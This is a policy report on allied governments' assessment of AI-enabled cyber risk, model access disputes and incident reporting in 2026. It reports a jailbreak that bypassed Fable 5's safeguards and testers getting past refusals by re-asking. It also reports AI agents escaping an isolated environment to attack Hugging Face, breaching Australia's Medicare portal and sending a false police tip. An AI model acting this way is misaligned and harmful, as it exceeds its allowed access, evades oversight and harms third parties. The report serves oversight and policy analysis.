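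The three agencies reached similar conclusions, but they exchange intelligence and may have relied on some of the same reports, so their agreement is weaker evidence than three independent assessments would be. Where their conclusions differ, it is hard to tell whether they disagree or had different evidence, because they published at different times and covered different periods.

The Five Eyes governments do not appear to have published a joint assessment that gives probabilities, over a stated period, for how AI will affect cyber attacks. The June 2026 call to action contains a shared warning but not the evidence behind it. Given their long intelligence partnership, the agencies may well have written a secret assessment together, but outsiders cannot confirm this.

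### The International AI Safety Report

Governments also draw on a shared review of published research, the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which appeared in February 2026. More than 100 independent experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio wrote it, with advice from a panel whose members come from over 30 countries and international organisations. Governments nominate people to the panel but do not write the report, so its conclusions are not official policy.

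The report finds that criminals and groups linked to states already use general-purpose AI in cyber operations. It cites a contest in which AI found 77% of the vulnerabilities in real software, the same share as in the DARPA final described earlier. It reaches no conclusion on whether attackers or defenders will benefit more, which is reasonable because the contest did not measure how quickly organisations install patches.

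A yearly report can give governments a common starting point, but it quickly goes out of date as models improve. This one came out two months before AISI reported the first complete attack on "The Last Ones". The experts also depend mainly on published evidence, so they may never see secret intelligence or unpublished tests that would change their conclusions.

### What companies share

AI developers often learn of misuse before governments do. In March 2025, the member companies of the Frontier Model Forum agreed to share information about flaws in their systems, threats to them, and model capabilities that could cause serious harm. If criminals find a way past one company's safeguards, a warning could help the others test for the same weakness before the criminals try to exploit it.

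The agreement is between companies, so it gives governments no right to the information. The amount that reaches governments is not public, and no count of the warnings members have exchanged appears to be available. Meserole's request to Congress for clearer rules suggests that legal uncertainty was still holding back some information in June 2026.

Companies can also share information with a government directly. AI developers did so before the NSA's warning about encryption in December 2026, and OpenAI worked with CAISI on the security of its agent. This can be fast, but it may leave other allied governments dependent on whichever government the company contacts first. The British and American institutes can share findings under their 2024 agreement, but a country without such an agreement may have to wait for a public report.

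### Who assesses what

| Assessment | Who carries it out | Is it joint? | Are the results public? |
|---|---|---|---|
| International Network exercises, 2024–2025 | Member institutes, with a few leading each exercise | Yes, with the work divided between members | Yes, mainly on testing methods |
| Tests of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1, 2024 | American and British institutes | Partly: the same models but different cyber tasks | Yes, except for Britain's biology findings |
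| Test of Kimi K3, 2026 | AISI and CAISI | Yes | Yes, as a preliminary assessment |
| Other tests by a single institute | AISI or CAISI | No, though they may exchange findings | Some |
| National threat assessments | Cyber agencies in Britain, Canada and Australia | No, though the agencies exchange intelligence | Yes, without the secret evidence |
| Five Eyes threat assessment of AI-enabled attacks | Unknown | Unknown | None found |
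| *International AI Safety Report* | Independent experts, with an international advisory panel | Yes, but governments do not write it | Yes |
| Frontier Model Forum warnings | Member companies | Between companies, not governments | No |

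## Who gets to test and use the models?

Most frontier models belong to American companies, so an ally that wants to test or use one depends on the company and the US government. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department barred Anthropic from giving foreigners access to its two newest models without a licence, and Anthropic turned the models off for everyone. The department withdrew the controls after 18 days but kept the option of imposing them again.

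### The order of 12 June

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which use the same underlying model, on 9 June. Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards against cyber misuse, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small number of approved defenders. In the weeks before the launch, the US government, AISI and private testers tried to get past Fable 5's safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). A person close to Anthropic said the government had approved the release, teiss' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* reports.

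The government then learned of a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way past the safeguards. With their method, Fable 5 identified several software vulnerabilities and in one case wrote code that showed how to exploit the flaw, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

At 5:21 pm Washington time on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter ordering it to get a licence before giving any foreign national access to either model. The order covered foreigners inside the United States and abroad, including Anthropic's own employees. News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) reports that the letter threatened criminal and civil penalties. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for all customers, including Americans. Its older models stayed available.

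The Commerce Department issued the order, although the White House may have influenced the decision. The letters show that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick signed the order and later withdrew it in his department's name, and Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) confirms that he signed it. Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026) called the order a White House directive, while Anthropic's statement mentioned only "the US government". Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the department's Bureau of Industry and Security, told a House committee in July that other agencies had not reviewed the decision and that it did not need their review, according to S&P Global (2026).

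### The stated reason

Lutnick's letter cited a risk that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern would use the models, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). Anthropic complained that he gave no details, and understood the bypass to be the real cause. Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* reports that a senior official blamed the controls on the company's "recklessness" in responding to problems with the release.

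These explanations are compatible, because a bypass is more worrying if a hostile intelligence service can use it. But they do not explain why the order also had to cover a hospital in Britain or a bank in Canada.

Anthropic also disputed how serious the bypass was. It gave the same exploit task to eight other models, including its own small Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, and all eight produced the same demonstration as Fable 5. If the results are right, the order did not keep this ability from anyone. But the tests are not independent evidence, because Anthropic ran them itself and wanted the controls lifted. The company concedes that someone will probably find a universal jailbreak, which would unlock a wide range of harmful abilities at once, so officials could reasonably worry about more than the one technique they had seen.

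### Is using a model an export?

The department used an "is informed" letter, which tells a single company in confidence that it needs a licence. This is much faster than writing a general rule, but lawyers doubted that it suited this case. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that the regulation Lutnick cited concerns military intelligence users from a defined set of countries, whereas his order covered foreigners from every country.

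It is also unclear whether using an online model counts as an export. American law treats the release of controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export to that person's home country. But someone who types a question into Fable 5 receives only an answer, not the model's parameters. Mayer Brown notes that the Bureau of Industry and Security said in three advisory opinions between 2009 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software is not an export if the underlying technology is not transferred. A bill before Congress would give the bureau power over remote access, which suggests that the bureau may not already have that power.

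The department could answer that foreign developers can copy some of a model's abilities through distillation, which means training their own models on huge numbers of its answers. According to the Harvard Law Review, this argument is unconvincing because the bureau's rules do not treat merely potential access to a technology as a release.

On 18 June, members of Congress asked the Commerce Department for its legal authority and its evidence (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls*, 2026). The question matters to allies because the department's reasoning could extend to almost any American AI service used from abroad.

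### What allied users lost

The best documented loss is commercial. SC Media UK reports that Legion, a legal technology company, sued on 23 June after its software developers in Canada lost access to the models. The order also interrupted work on cyber defence. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported that the loss of access had stunted the cyber capabilities of allies around the world, but gave no figures.

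The licence requirement made no exception for friendly countries. A British tester at AISI who had helped check Fable 5's safeguards in May would have needed a licence to repeat the test in late June. There is no public information on how much testing AISI had to stop.

The practical damage was probably limited, because allied defenders could still use Anthropic's older models and other companies' models, and 18 days is a short time in most security programmes. The political effect was larger, as the Associated Press reported in Newsday (2026) that the dispute fed European distrust of American dominance in AI ahead of the G7 summit.

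### "Trusted partners" at Évian

G7 leaders met in Évian three days after the order. The Jerusalem Post (2026) reports that at the opening dinner on 15 June, representatives of several countries raised wider access to the models with American officials, mainly Lutnick. They discussed letting a limited number of "trusted partners" use the models despite the ban, according to three diplomatic sources cited in Reuters' *G7 leaders discuss 'trusted partners' access for cutting-edge US AI models* (2026).

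One of the sources said the partners could be countries or companies. If Canada were a partner, for example, its government might decide which Canadian power companies could use a model. If the partners were companies, American officials could approve a Canadian bank but turn down Canada's cyber agency.

French President Emmanuel Macron pushed hardest in public. He discussed the idea with other leaders and technology executives, including the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI, according to Bloomberg's *Macron Seeks Way Around Trump’s Ban on Anthropic’s AI Models* (2026). Several AI company chiefs joined the leaders for a working session on access to frontier models, which the G7 Research Group describes as a first for a G7 summit. Macron said he expected progress within weeks, according to Stargardter's *At G7, Macron says he expects progress on broadening access*.

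Access returned within weeks, but through talks between Anthropic and the US government. On 26 June Lutnick lifted the licence requirement on Mythos 5 for "certain trusted partners" named in an annex to his letter. Anthropic described them as US organisations that operate and defend critical infrastructure. Their foreign employees could use the model too, so a French engineer at an American power company on the list regained access, while a power company in France did not. Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time".

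On 30 June he withdrew the controls on both models, and Fable 5 was available worldwide again the next day. Anthropic was still working with the government to extend Mythos 5 to more of its domestic and international partners, although it no longer needed a licence to do so.

In return, Anthropic had trained a new safety classifier that it said blocked the technique in Amazon's report in over 99% of cases. The classifier also blocks more harmless programming requests than before. The company had also promised US agencies earlier access to its most capable models, quick warnings about serious jailbreaks, and staff and computing power for joint research. It made no matching promises to allied governments. Lutnick warned that he could reimpose the licence requirement if Anthropic broke its commitments, according to *Trump Administration Lifts Export Bans on Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5*.

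The G7 scheme lost its immediate purpose once there was no ban to be exempt from, and no list of partner countries appears to have followed. The Five Eyes ministers' August promise of timely access did not create one either. The White House has a "trusted partner" programme for companies that want models before their public release, but The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House’s AI Whitelist* describes uncertainty about how it works. EconoTimes' *United States Joins Eight Partners in AI Safeguard Accord* (2026) reports that the United States and eight partners reached an agreement in November, but it concerns protecting AI technologies and supply networks from risks involving China, rather than deciding which allies may use a model.

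### American review before release

President Trump created the voluntary American review of frontier models in Executive Order 14409 of 2 June, ten days before the Anthropic letter. Under the official text, Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), a developer can give the government up to 30 days with a model and work with officials to choose which "trusted partners" get it early.

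The 30 days come before the release to partners, which may itself come before the public release. Suppose a developer gives American officials a finished model on 1 March. The officials could have it to themselves until the end of the month, selected companies could start using it in April, and the public might wait until May. The order has no provision for allied governments, so an ally would get the model in April only if the developer and American officials selected it as a partner.

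The order also rules out using its review process to create a compulsory licence for new models. This did not protect Anthropic, because Lutnick relied on export control law instead. Developers can refuse a review, but they still have reason to cooperate because the government can use other powers against a release it opposes. On 26 June, when the first Mythos 5 users got their access back, another developer announced that, at the government's request, it was releasing its new models to a small group first. It called this a "short-term step", according to Mayer Brown.

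Forlini (2026) reported in *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* that the White House has no plans to publish the review framework and that only companies that may take part will know the details. Secrecy about the cyber tasks is sensible, but allied governments that cannot see the framework will find it hard to judge what an American approval means for their own networks.

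### How allied agencies get access

The most useful access for testing comes from agreements between AI institutes and developers. Events in September and October 2026 showed how easily this access can stop.

Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 to approved partners on 1 September without first letting AISI test it, although American organisations had been able to. This was the first time Anthropic had left AISI out, according to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, which cites the Financial Times. The British government replied that AISI had just tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before the model's public release. Because AISI had agreements with several developers, it could still test some of the newest models.

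Washington also asked OpenAI, Anthropic and other developers not to give AISI new models before release. Kommersant's *США уступили Британии и разрешили передавать ей ИИ-модели для проверки* (2026) reports that officials argued the United States should test first because the developers were American. The newspaper dates the request to late September and says it led to AISI not testing Mythos 5.1. That order of events is doubtful because Anthropic had released the model weeks earlier. Either the request came sooner than reported or Anthropic had another reason for releasing the model without AISI's tests, which it has not explained.

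The Trump administration dropped the request in October, according to a Telegraph report cited in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, confirmed on 12 October that AISI would keep its access to the most powerful models before release. When Bloomberg asked him how long the access would last, he said that a country relying on someone else's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome" (NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*). AISI's December results for two Astra models with their safeguards off suggest its work with OpenAI, at least, continued.

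Cyber agencies can also use the models themselves, as New Zealand's National Cyber Security Centre does. An agency may need only an ordinary customer contract to use a publicly available model. But an agency with only that contract would have lost access to Fable 5 in June along with everyone else, interrupting any work it was doing with the model.

Companies also run restricted programmes for defenders. Anthropic started Project Glasswing in April 2026 so that selected organisations could use Mythos Preview to find vulnerabilities before attackers had a comparable tool. By June about 200 organisations had access, including the US government, according to NDTV Profit's *Explained* (2026). OpenAI has a similar programme, Daybreak, whose members can use a model with fewer restrictions than the public version. This helps defenders because strong safeguards often block them from searching for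 flaws.

Being in an allied country does not guarantee access. Six weeks after the Bank of England first became concerned about Mythos, British banks still could not use it to test their defences. The Bank of England's governor, Andrew Bailey, attributed the delay to US politics, according to Traders Union's *UK banks remain blocked from Mythos AI access*. Banks could still benefit when software companies in the programme fixed their products, but those fixes would not cover software the banks had written themselves.

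### Tight access or wide access

The case for tight access starts with the models' hacking skill. Anthropic says Mythos 5 finds and exploits vulnerabilities better than all but the most skilled human experts. Each new user gives someone another chance to steal a password or misuse an account. If each organisation in a programme independently had a 0.1% chance a year of letting an attacker in, the chance of at least one break-in in a year would be 18% with 200 organisations (1 − 0.999²⁰⁰) and 63% with 1,000.

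This is a good reason to choose users carefully, but nationality is a poor way to do it. The June order excluded the staff of allied cyber agencies, but if Anthropic had been able to sort its customers by citizenship, an American criminal could have kept using Fable 5. Attackers can also turn to other models. Ronen Shetelboim, an executive at the security company Cycode, pointed to reports that the Chinese open-weight model GLM-5.2 matches Mythos at detecting vulnerabilities. But in the British and American tests in July, GLM-5.2 was well behind the best American models at writing exploits, so restricting those models still denied attackers some capability.

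The delay is only useful if defenders get the model during it. Suppose attackers will have a comparable model *L* days after its first release to defenders. If an ally gets access *E* days late and then needs *R* days to find and repair its flaws, it is exposed for

max(0, *E* + *R* − *L*)

days. The table assumes that attackers need 60 days to catch up and that repairs take 50.

| Ally's access | Repairs finished | Exposure |
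|---|---|---|
| Immediate | Day 50 | None |
| 18 days late, the length of the June controls | Day 68 | 8 days |
| 30 days late, the longest government review | Day 80 | 20 days |

France made a similar argument at Évian. It considered withholding the models from allies dangerous in itself, because governments need strong tools to protect energy, water and health networks, according to Al Majalla's *The G7 grapples with the politics of AI access* (2026). Sharing the models would also benefit the United States, since American companies have suppliers and customers in allied countries.

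Giving more organisations access to the models does not guarantee that they will fix the flaws they find. Many organisations take weeks to fix flaws that attackers are already known to use, and a model that finds hundreds of new ones could delay urgent repairs further. An ally with too few engineers might gain more from hiring some than from a place in Glasswing. Limited capacity for repairs weakens the case for giving every organisation access at once, but not for including cyber agencies and the operators of critical systems, which can act on what they find.

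### Depending on Washington

Allies also object that a coalition is weaker when one member can switch off a tool the others rely on. In June they had no warning and no formal way to appeal. A country that expects another cutoff may hesitate to build its defences around American models, even while they are the best available.

The United States replies that the government closest to the developers should be able to stop a dangerous release quickly, and that consulting a dozen allies first could take too long. Washington also gave way both times, after 18 days in June and within weeks in the dispute over AISI. But Britain regained its access because its ministers lobbied for it. Smaller allies have less to offer in return, and Britain's success gave them no right to the same treatment.

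So far, allies have mostly tried to secure their access to American models rather than replace them. Researchers at the University of Surrey recommend that Britain negotiate access guarantees between governments, because commercial contracts did not help customers in June. They also recommend that Britain invest in the AI capability a mid-sized country can afford, especially skilled people, and keep paying for basic security. A guarantee would give Washington more reason not to cut off access suddenly, but in an emergency it might still put American security first.

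Using several suppliers also offers some protection. The Japanese company Sakana AI has built Fugu, a system that directs several frontier models and could in principle continue with the others if one became unavailable, though it still depends on the companies that make those models. An open-weight model is safer in this respect because a government can keep a copy on its own computers, and no foreign ministry can withdraw it. France's Mistral and several Chinese companies make such models. However, the strongest American models are still better at cyber attack, so a government that relied only on open models would be testing its defences against weaker attacks.

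## What has not been assessed or agreed?

Allied governments have published no criteria for which AI models need official scrutiny, no common scale of cyber risk, and no procedure for warning one another when a developer's AI agent breaks into someone else's systems. Some of these may exist in secret. Others probably do not exist yet because nobody has collected the data. A government could release a secret threshold within days, but collecting the missing data may take years.

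### Which models need scrutiny

In August the Five Country Ministerial discussed which characteristics of a model may call for extra scrutiny, but the ministers listed none, and the five governments appear to have published none since. The United States may have defined such characteristics in secret, because under the June executive order the NSA's director decides which models cross a classified cyber threshold. There is no public information on whether the other four governments know or accept that threshold.

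AI companies have published their own criteria, which differ a good deal. The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) collects them. Amazon's threshold is a model that gives a moderately skilled person material help in discovering valuable new vulnerabilities and automating attacks on them. Anthropic's is a model that can significantly enhance or automate sophisticated, destructive attacks. Meta's first threshold is a model that can take over a well-protected company network from start to finish.

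Officials could disagree about whether a model has crossed a threshold even when they apply the same criterion. When GPT-6.2 Astra took over AISI's hardened network, it did something close to what Meta describes. But Meta's example of good protection is a fully patched network, and AISI's lacked the patches released from September onwards. The Frontier Model Forum acknowledges that there is little consensus on what counts as best practice in security.

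Governments would also have to choose what kind of threshold to use. The Forum compares four:

| Basis of the threshold | Advantage | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power used in training | Easiest to measure | More computing power does not always mean more risk |
| What the model can do in tests | Closer to the danger than computing power | Tests may measure the wrong abilities |
| Contribution to a defined attack scenario | Direct link to real harm | Realistic scenarios are hard to define and test |
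| Estimated likelihood or severity of harm | Measures risk directly | Estimates are complex and uncertain |

The Forum suggests combining two of them, with computing power as a first filter and then a comparison with an older reference model. Governments could publish such a rule without revealing their test tasks. Copying the companies' criteria would not be enough, because most of those concern help for unskilled attackers. The companies generally set no threshold for help to highly skilled, well-funded groups, which are a main concern of the Five Eyes agencies.

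### From a test score to a level of risk

Even if governments agreed on which tests to run, they would still need to turn the scores into a level of risk, which the Forum lists as an open question. Many companies refer to "significant" or "material" help for attackers but share no definition of either word. It is also unclear whether a model that helps many beginners a little is more dangerous than one that helps a single skilled group a lot. The invented figures below show how much this can matter.

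| | Model A, used by beginners | Model B, used by a skilled group |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks attempted in a year | 10,000 | 20 |
| Success rate without the model | 0.1% | 5% |
| Success rate with the model | 0.3% | 10% |
| Extra successful attacks | 20 | 1 |
| Damage from each success | $50,000 | $50 million |
| Extra damage in a year | $1 million | $50 million |

A scale based on improvement would rank Model A as more dangerous than Model B because A triples the success rate and B doubles it, even though B does 50 times as much extra damage.

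An AI institute can estimate how much a model changes the success rate of attacks, at least in a simulation, but it usually cannot learn from the model how many attacks criminals will attempt or what each will cost. Those figures have to come from cyber agencies, insurers and victims. The gap persists partly because this knowledge is split between organisations, and better tests alone will not close it.

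Governments have made some progress on methods. The G7 began discussing how to compare risk assessments in May 2026, and the International Network finished its first document on good testing practice in July. Neither had published a common scale by early December. There is also no agreed scale for incidents that have already happened. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), by the American agencies NIST, NSA and CISA, leaves severity scores to future work.

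As a modest first step, governments could report results in shared bands. One band could cover models that complete an attack on an undefended network in at least half of their attempts, and another could cover models that can also get past active defenders. Each government could then add its own estimate of how many attackers would use a model and what they would attack.

### How much AI has changed real attacks

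Official warnings have become more dramatic. Australia warned of "unprecedented" AI-powered attacks in October 2026 (Euronews, *Australia warns of ‘unprecedented’ AI-powered cyberattacks. Here’s why*, 2026), and Burnham's claim about AI-assisted attacks in Britain followed in November. But no allied government appears to have published an estimate of how many attacks would have happened without AI, what they would have cost, or how often they would have succeeded.

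Such an estimate needs a baseline, and the number of reported attacks is a poor one. Suppose a country suffers 1,000 serious attacks in each of two years. If victims report 40% of them in the first year and 48% in the second, the official count rises by 20%, from 400 to 480, even though the number of attacks has not changed. Public warnings about AI could themselves make victims more willing to report.

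Investigators also have to recognise AI in attacks that rarely show clear signs of it, and both missed cases and false attributions can distort the trend. Suppose attackers use AI in 100 of 1,000 attacks, and investigators recognise half of those but wrongly attribute 10% of the other 900 to AI. They would report 140 AI-assisted attacks, 90 of them wrongly. If attackers then doubled their use of AI to 200 of 1,000 attacks, the reported figure would rise by only 29%, to 180.

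Even detecting every use of AI in cyberattacks would not show what AI had caused. A criminal who once wrote his own deceptive emails and now uses a model to write them has carried out an AI-assisted attack, but he might have attacked the same victim anyway. Success rates are even harder to measure, because they require a count of failed attempts, which many organisations never notice.

Developers can see some misuse in their customers' accounts, and intelligence services may know a lot about particular hacking groups, so together they may know more than has been made public. Their knowledge is unlikely to be complete, because attackers who run an open-weight model on their own machines leave no records with a developer.

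Governments could first agree on definitions that separate attacks in which AI wrote text, wrote code, or ran the intrusion. They could then investigate a random sample of incidents in depth each year instead of relying on the most striking cases. If AI played a part in about 10% of incidents, a sample of 200 would estimate that share to within about four percentage points, provided investigators could recognise AI's role. Using the same methods each year would show whether the share was changing.

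### Whether AI helps attackers or defenders more

Some organisations may be especially exposed. Olivia Shen of the University of Sydney's United States Studies Centre told CNN, in an article that Scripps News republished, that small and medium-sized businesses that had spent too little on security would be "like sitting ducks". Cyber Daily reported that the Five Eyes agencies call unsupported old systems "strategic liabilities". Both judgements are reasonable, but neither measures how much AI has increased the danger.

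Officials disagree about whether defenders need the best models. Australia's Department of Home Affairs expects frontier AI to shorten attacks from days to hours. But iTnews' *Gov urges agencies to fix security basics before buying into frontier AI* reports that the department told government bodies they "do not need access to the most advanced frontier AI models to stay protected" and pointed them to established security measures. France argued almost the opposite at Évian. If Australia is right, clearing its backlog of security fixes should concern a small ally more than its place in an American access programme.

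Cyber ranges cannot settle the question while they lack active defenders. The evidence on industrial equipment is especially thin. AISI's "Cooling Tower" simulates a single site, and a power company cannot let a model attack a working plant. Small firms are hard to study because many keep few security records and may never discover an intrusion.

A government could get better evidence from a field trial that offers an AI security tool to a random half of a group of small firms and gives the other half the usual advice. Suppose that 5% of firms suffer a serious intrusion in a normal year and that the tool halves this to 2.5%. By the standard formula for comparing two proportions, the trial would need about 900 firms in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. A national government could run a trial that large. The trial could be much smaller if researchers instead measured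 how quickly firms installed patches, although faster patching is only indirect evidence of fewer intrusions.

Operators of industrial systems could lend retired equipment to the institutes for testers to attack safely. Some of this work may already be under way in secret, particularly in the United States, where the NSA employs both attackers and defenders. Secret data is less likely to explain the gap for small firms, because the government would need thousands of ordinary businesses to help collect it.

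### How long open-weight models stay behind

Once an open-weight model is public, access controls do not work on it and users can remove its safeguards. Defenders therefore have limited time between when a dangerous ability appears in a closed model and when it appears in one that anyone can download.

AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from July 2026, estimates that two leading Chinese models are 4 to 7 months behind the frontier. The institute had measured a lag of 6 to 10 months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. It matched each open model with an older closed model that performed about as well on 70 single tasks and the institute's simulated networks.

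| Open-weight model | Comparable closed model on single tasks | Result on "The Last Ones" |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6, released 4 months earlier | Similar to Claude Opus 4.5, released almost 7 months earlier |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | Claude Opus 4.5, released 5 months earlier | Below Claude Sonnet 4.5, released 7 months earlier |

The range of 4 to 7 months describes GLM-5.2 better than DeepSeek V4-Pro. On the simulated company network, V4-Pro did worse than a closed model that was 7 months older and not among the best of its time, so it probably lagged by more than 7 months on whole attacks. AISI treats the network results as weaker evidence because it has fewer of them. It also did little to get the best performance from the open models, so it may have underestimated them slightly.

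Low prices make these models more useful to criminals than one would expect from their scores. A full-length attempt on the network cost about $85 with either Claude Opus model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. An attacker could make about 70 attempts with DeepSeek's model for the price of one with Claude. DeepSeek's model sometimes refused a task, but the testers got past the refusals by asking again.

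The estimate does not predict how soon an open model will match Mythos Preview, which was a much larger advance than earlier models. If the same lag applied, a matching open model would have appeared between August and November 2026. In the joint British and American test, Kimi K3 got about as far through "The Last Ones" as Claude Opus 4.6, which was five months older. On the browser exploits, Kimi K3 scored 32%, far below the leading American models' average of 76.2%, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. The lag therefore depends on the skill being tested. AISI planned to repeat its comparison with Kimi K3, but no newer estimate appears to be public.

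Four months would be enough for many repairs, but more time would not help with the known flaws that organisations never fully fix.

Allies have no published plan for this period, and any G7 limit on open releases would not bind Chinese developers. With a regular estimate of the lag, agencies would at least know how long they have and could use it to decide which software to check first whenever a closed model gains a new ability.

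### Countries outside these groups

Most countries outside the Five Eyes and the G7 get neither private warnings before an announcement nor early access to the models, though a flaw in a popular database is as dangerous in Jakarta or Lima as in London. The main public warnings are open to everyone, and some of these countries have joined parts of the work. Kenya belongs to the International Network, and agencies from Chile and Nigeria endorsed the 2023 guidelines.

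In December, AI companies told American agencies what they had found about encryption before the public knew. A finance ministry outside the allied groups may have learned of it from the news, at the same time as any attacker who had not already discovered it. Allies may have privately warned some countries, but there appears to be no public assessment of which ones were warned or how exposed the others are.

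Governments restrict early warnings because each additional recipient could leak them before a patch is ready. Yet leaving other countries out also puts the allies' foreign suppliers at risk. Vendors' patches solve part of the problem, but they don't fix software that a country's tax office or hospitals wrote themselves.

In November, Burnham offered to open AISI's expertise to other countries. This was a step forward, but the offer did not include access to the models. A more complete arrangement would warn trusted cyber agencies outside the groups on the day a patch appears, with enough technical detail for them to act. The warning would reveal little that attackers could not soon work out from the patch.

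### When a developer's own agents break in

The Sydney communiqué describes the risks of AI "when used by malicious actors". In 2026, however, AI agents also entered outside systems without an attacker's instructions. The two cases with the largest political effect both involved OpenAI.

The first victim was Hugging Face, a platform where people share open-weight models and other AI software. OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) dates the attack to 11–13 July. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, and four days later OpenAI found that its agents had probably carried it out after leaving the isolated environment where they were working. METR investigated independently and found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had taken part.

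OpenAI notified the European Union of the incident. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) reports that the EU's AI Office considered the disclosure insufficient and opened an investigation. California officials said the incident fell below the state's threshold for mandatory reporting, according to GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*.

The second case began in June, when an OpenAI agent looking for information on health spending gained unauthorised access to the statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. OpenAI said it discovered this in August and had no evidence that the agent had reached patients' records, according to ČT24's *Austrálie zpřísní dohled nad umělou inteligencí, reaguje na incident spojený s OpenAI*. The company emailed a general government address on 10 September. Știrile ProTV's *Premierul Australiei vrea sancțiuni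 penale pentru companiile de IA care încalcă regulile* reports that the message took several more days to reach the national cyber security centre. OpenAI later apologised for its handling of the case.

Australia's government ordered a rapid review and accepted all 18 of its recommendations on 10 November. CNA's *Australia tightens AI oversight rules after OpenAI agent breached government website* reports that companies will have to tell the government immediately when their models go rogue. But the published recommendations only ask officials to consider such a duty and set no start date, as EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) points out. The government plans a new regulator and intends to bring a bill to parliament in 2027. It has not released the review's findings, according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare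 Breach* (2026), so some of the missing information exists but officials are withholding it.

### How long the warning takes

OpenAI told Australia about the breach 84 days after it happened, according to *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, a TechRadar opinion article by a co-founder of the security company Mitiga. OpenAI did not know about the breach for roughly the first seven of those twelve weeks, so a strict reporting deadline would have shortened only the remaining five. Governments that want earlier warnings therefore also need developers to monitor their agents better.

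*The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes another case with the same pattern. A model that Anthropic was testing sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police in July. Anthropic detected the tip in late September and told the police in early October.

Manifold Security, an AI security company, has collected 59 public incidents in which agents took harmful actions their operators did not intend. IT Brew's *What does good rogue agent disclosure etiquette look like?* reports that the median time from the first action to disclosure was 70 days, and that only 12% of the disclosures gave the exact model and version. The figures exclude incidents that companies never disclosed, so they may make disclosure look better than it is.

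### Who would have to report

Existing and planned rules use different deadlines, and most have a high threshold. The table draws on Fischer and Presta except for the federal entries.

| Authority | Requirement | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| California | Report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | Narrow definition |
| New York and Illinois, from 2027 | Report within 72 hours | Much the same definition |
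| European Union | Report serious incidents without undue delay | Unclear whether the Hugging Face attack qualifies |
| White House task force, October 2026 | Developers "must immediately disclose" incidents | Officials were still designing the process |
| US federal agencies, October 2026 | Share incidents and near-misses with American agencies | Voluntary |

The federal agencies NIST, NSA and CISA have at least defined the problem. They call it a "control incident" when an AI agent takes significant actions that nobody told it to take and that break the limits its operator set. A near-miss is an event that created a foreseeable risk of a control incident. A control incident has an AI system as its source, and a cyber security incident has a computer system or information as its target. One event can therefore be both, as the Hugging Face attack was.

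This distinction could cause trouble between allies by leaving each government with only part of the explanation for an incident. Suppose an American company's agent enters a hospital's computers in New Zealand during a test. The company sees a control incident and may tell the American agencies, while the hospital sees an ordinary intrusion and calls New Zealand's cyber centre. If a criminal had secretly redirected the agent, the intrusion would no longer count as a control incident under the American definition, but the hospital could not know that from its own records.

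The American agencies advise companies to coordinate with affected parties. But the named recipients of information on control incidents and near-misses are the renamed CAISI and the NSA, according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*. Those agencies could warn New Zealand through Five Eyes channels, though no public rule requires them to. A victim in Brazil, which is outside the Five Eyes, would have even less assurance of a warning.

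The operator may also be a government. Eurasia Review's *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker* notes that agents took unauthorised actions in the real world in 10 of 122 runs in AISI's July tests. Investigators found no resulting harm. The tests deliberately allowed internet access and removed some safeguards, so the figure does not describe ordinary products. But an AI institute that tests another country's model could have to report an incident in which the developer, the victim and the tester are all in different countries.

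No allied body has a public mandate to coordinate such a case. The Five Eyes cyber agencies are used to urgent work but include only five countries, and the G7's high-level group was still an option in October. Allies may well have exchanged details of the Hugging Face and Medicare cases in private, but the next victim would not learn from that whom to call.

The United States has made more progress domestically. In November, NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) listed information sharing and clearer responsibilities among the subjects for future work. NIST also plans to update its main incident-response guidance and may add a separate part on misuse, malfunctions and unintended actions, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*. The allies appear to have no equivalent joint plan.

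Allied governments could begin with one contact point in each country and a common form. The form would need to record what the operator told the agent to do, which limit the agent broke, which systems it reached, and whether it had stopped. GovAI recommends that reporting rules also cover near-misses and incidents during training and internal use, where many of the known cases began.

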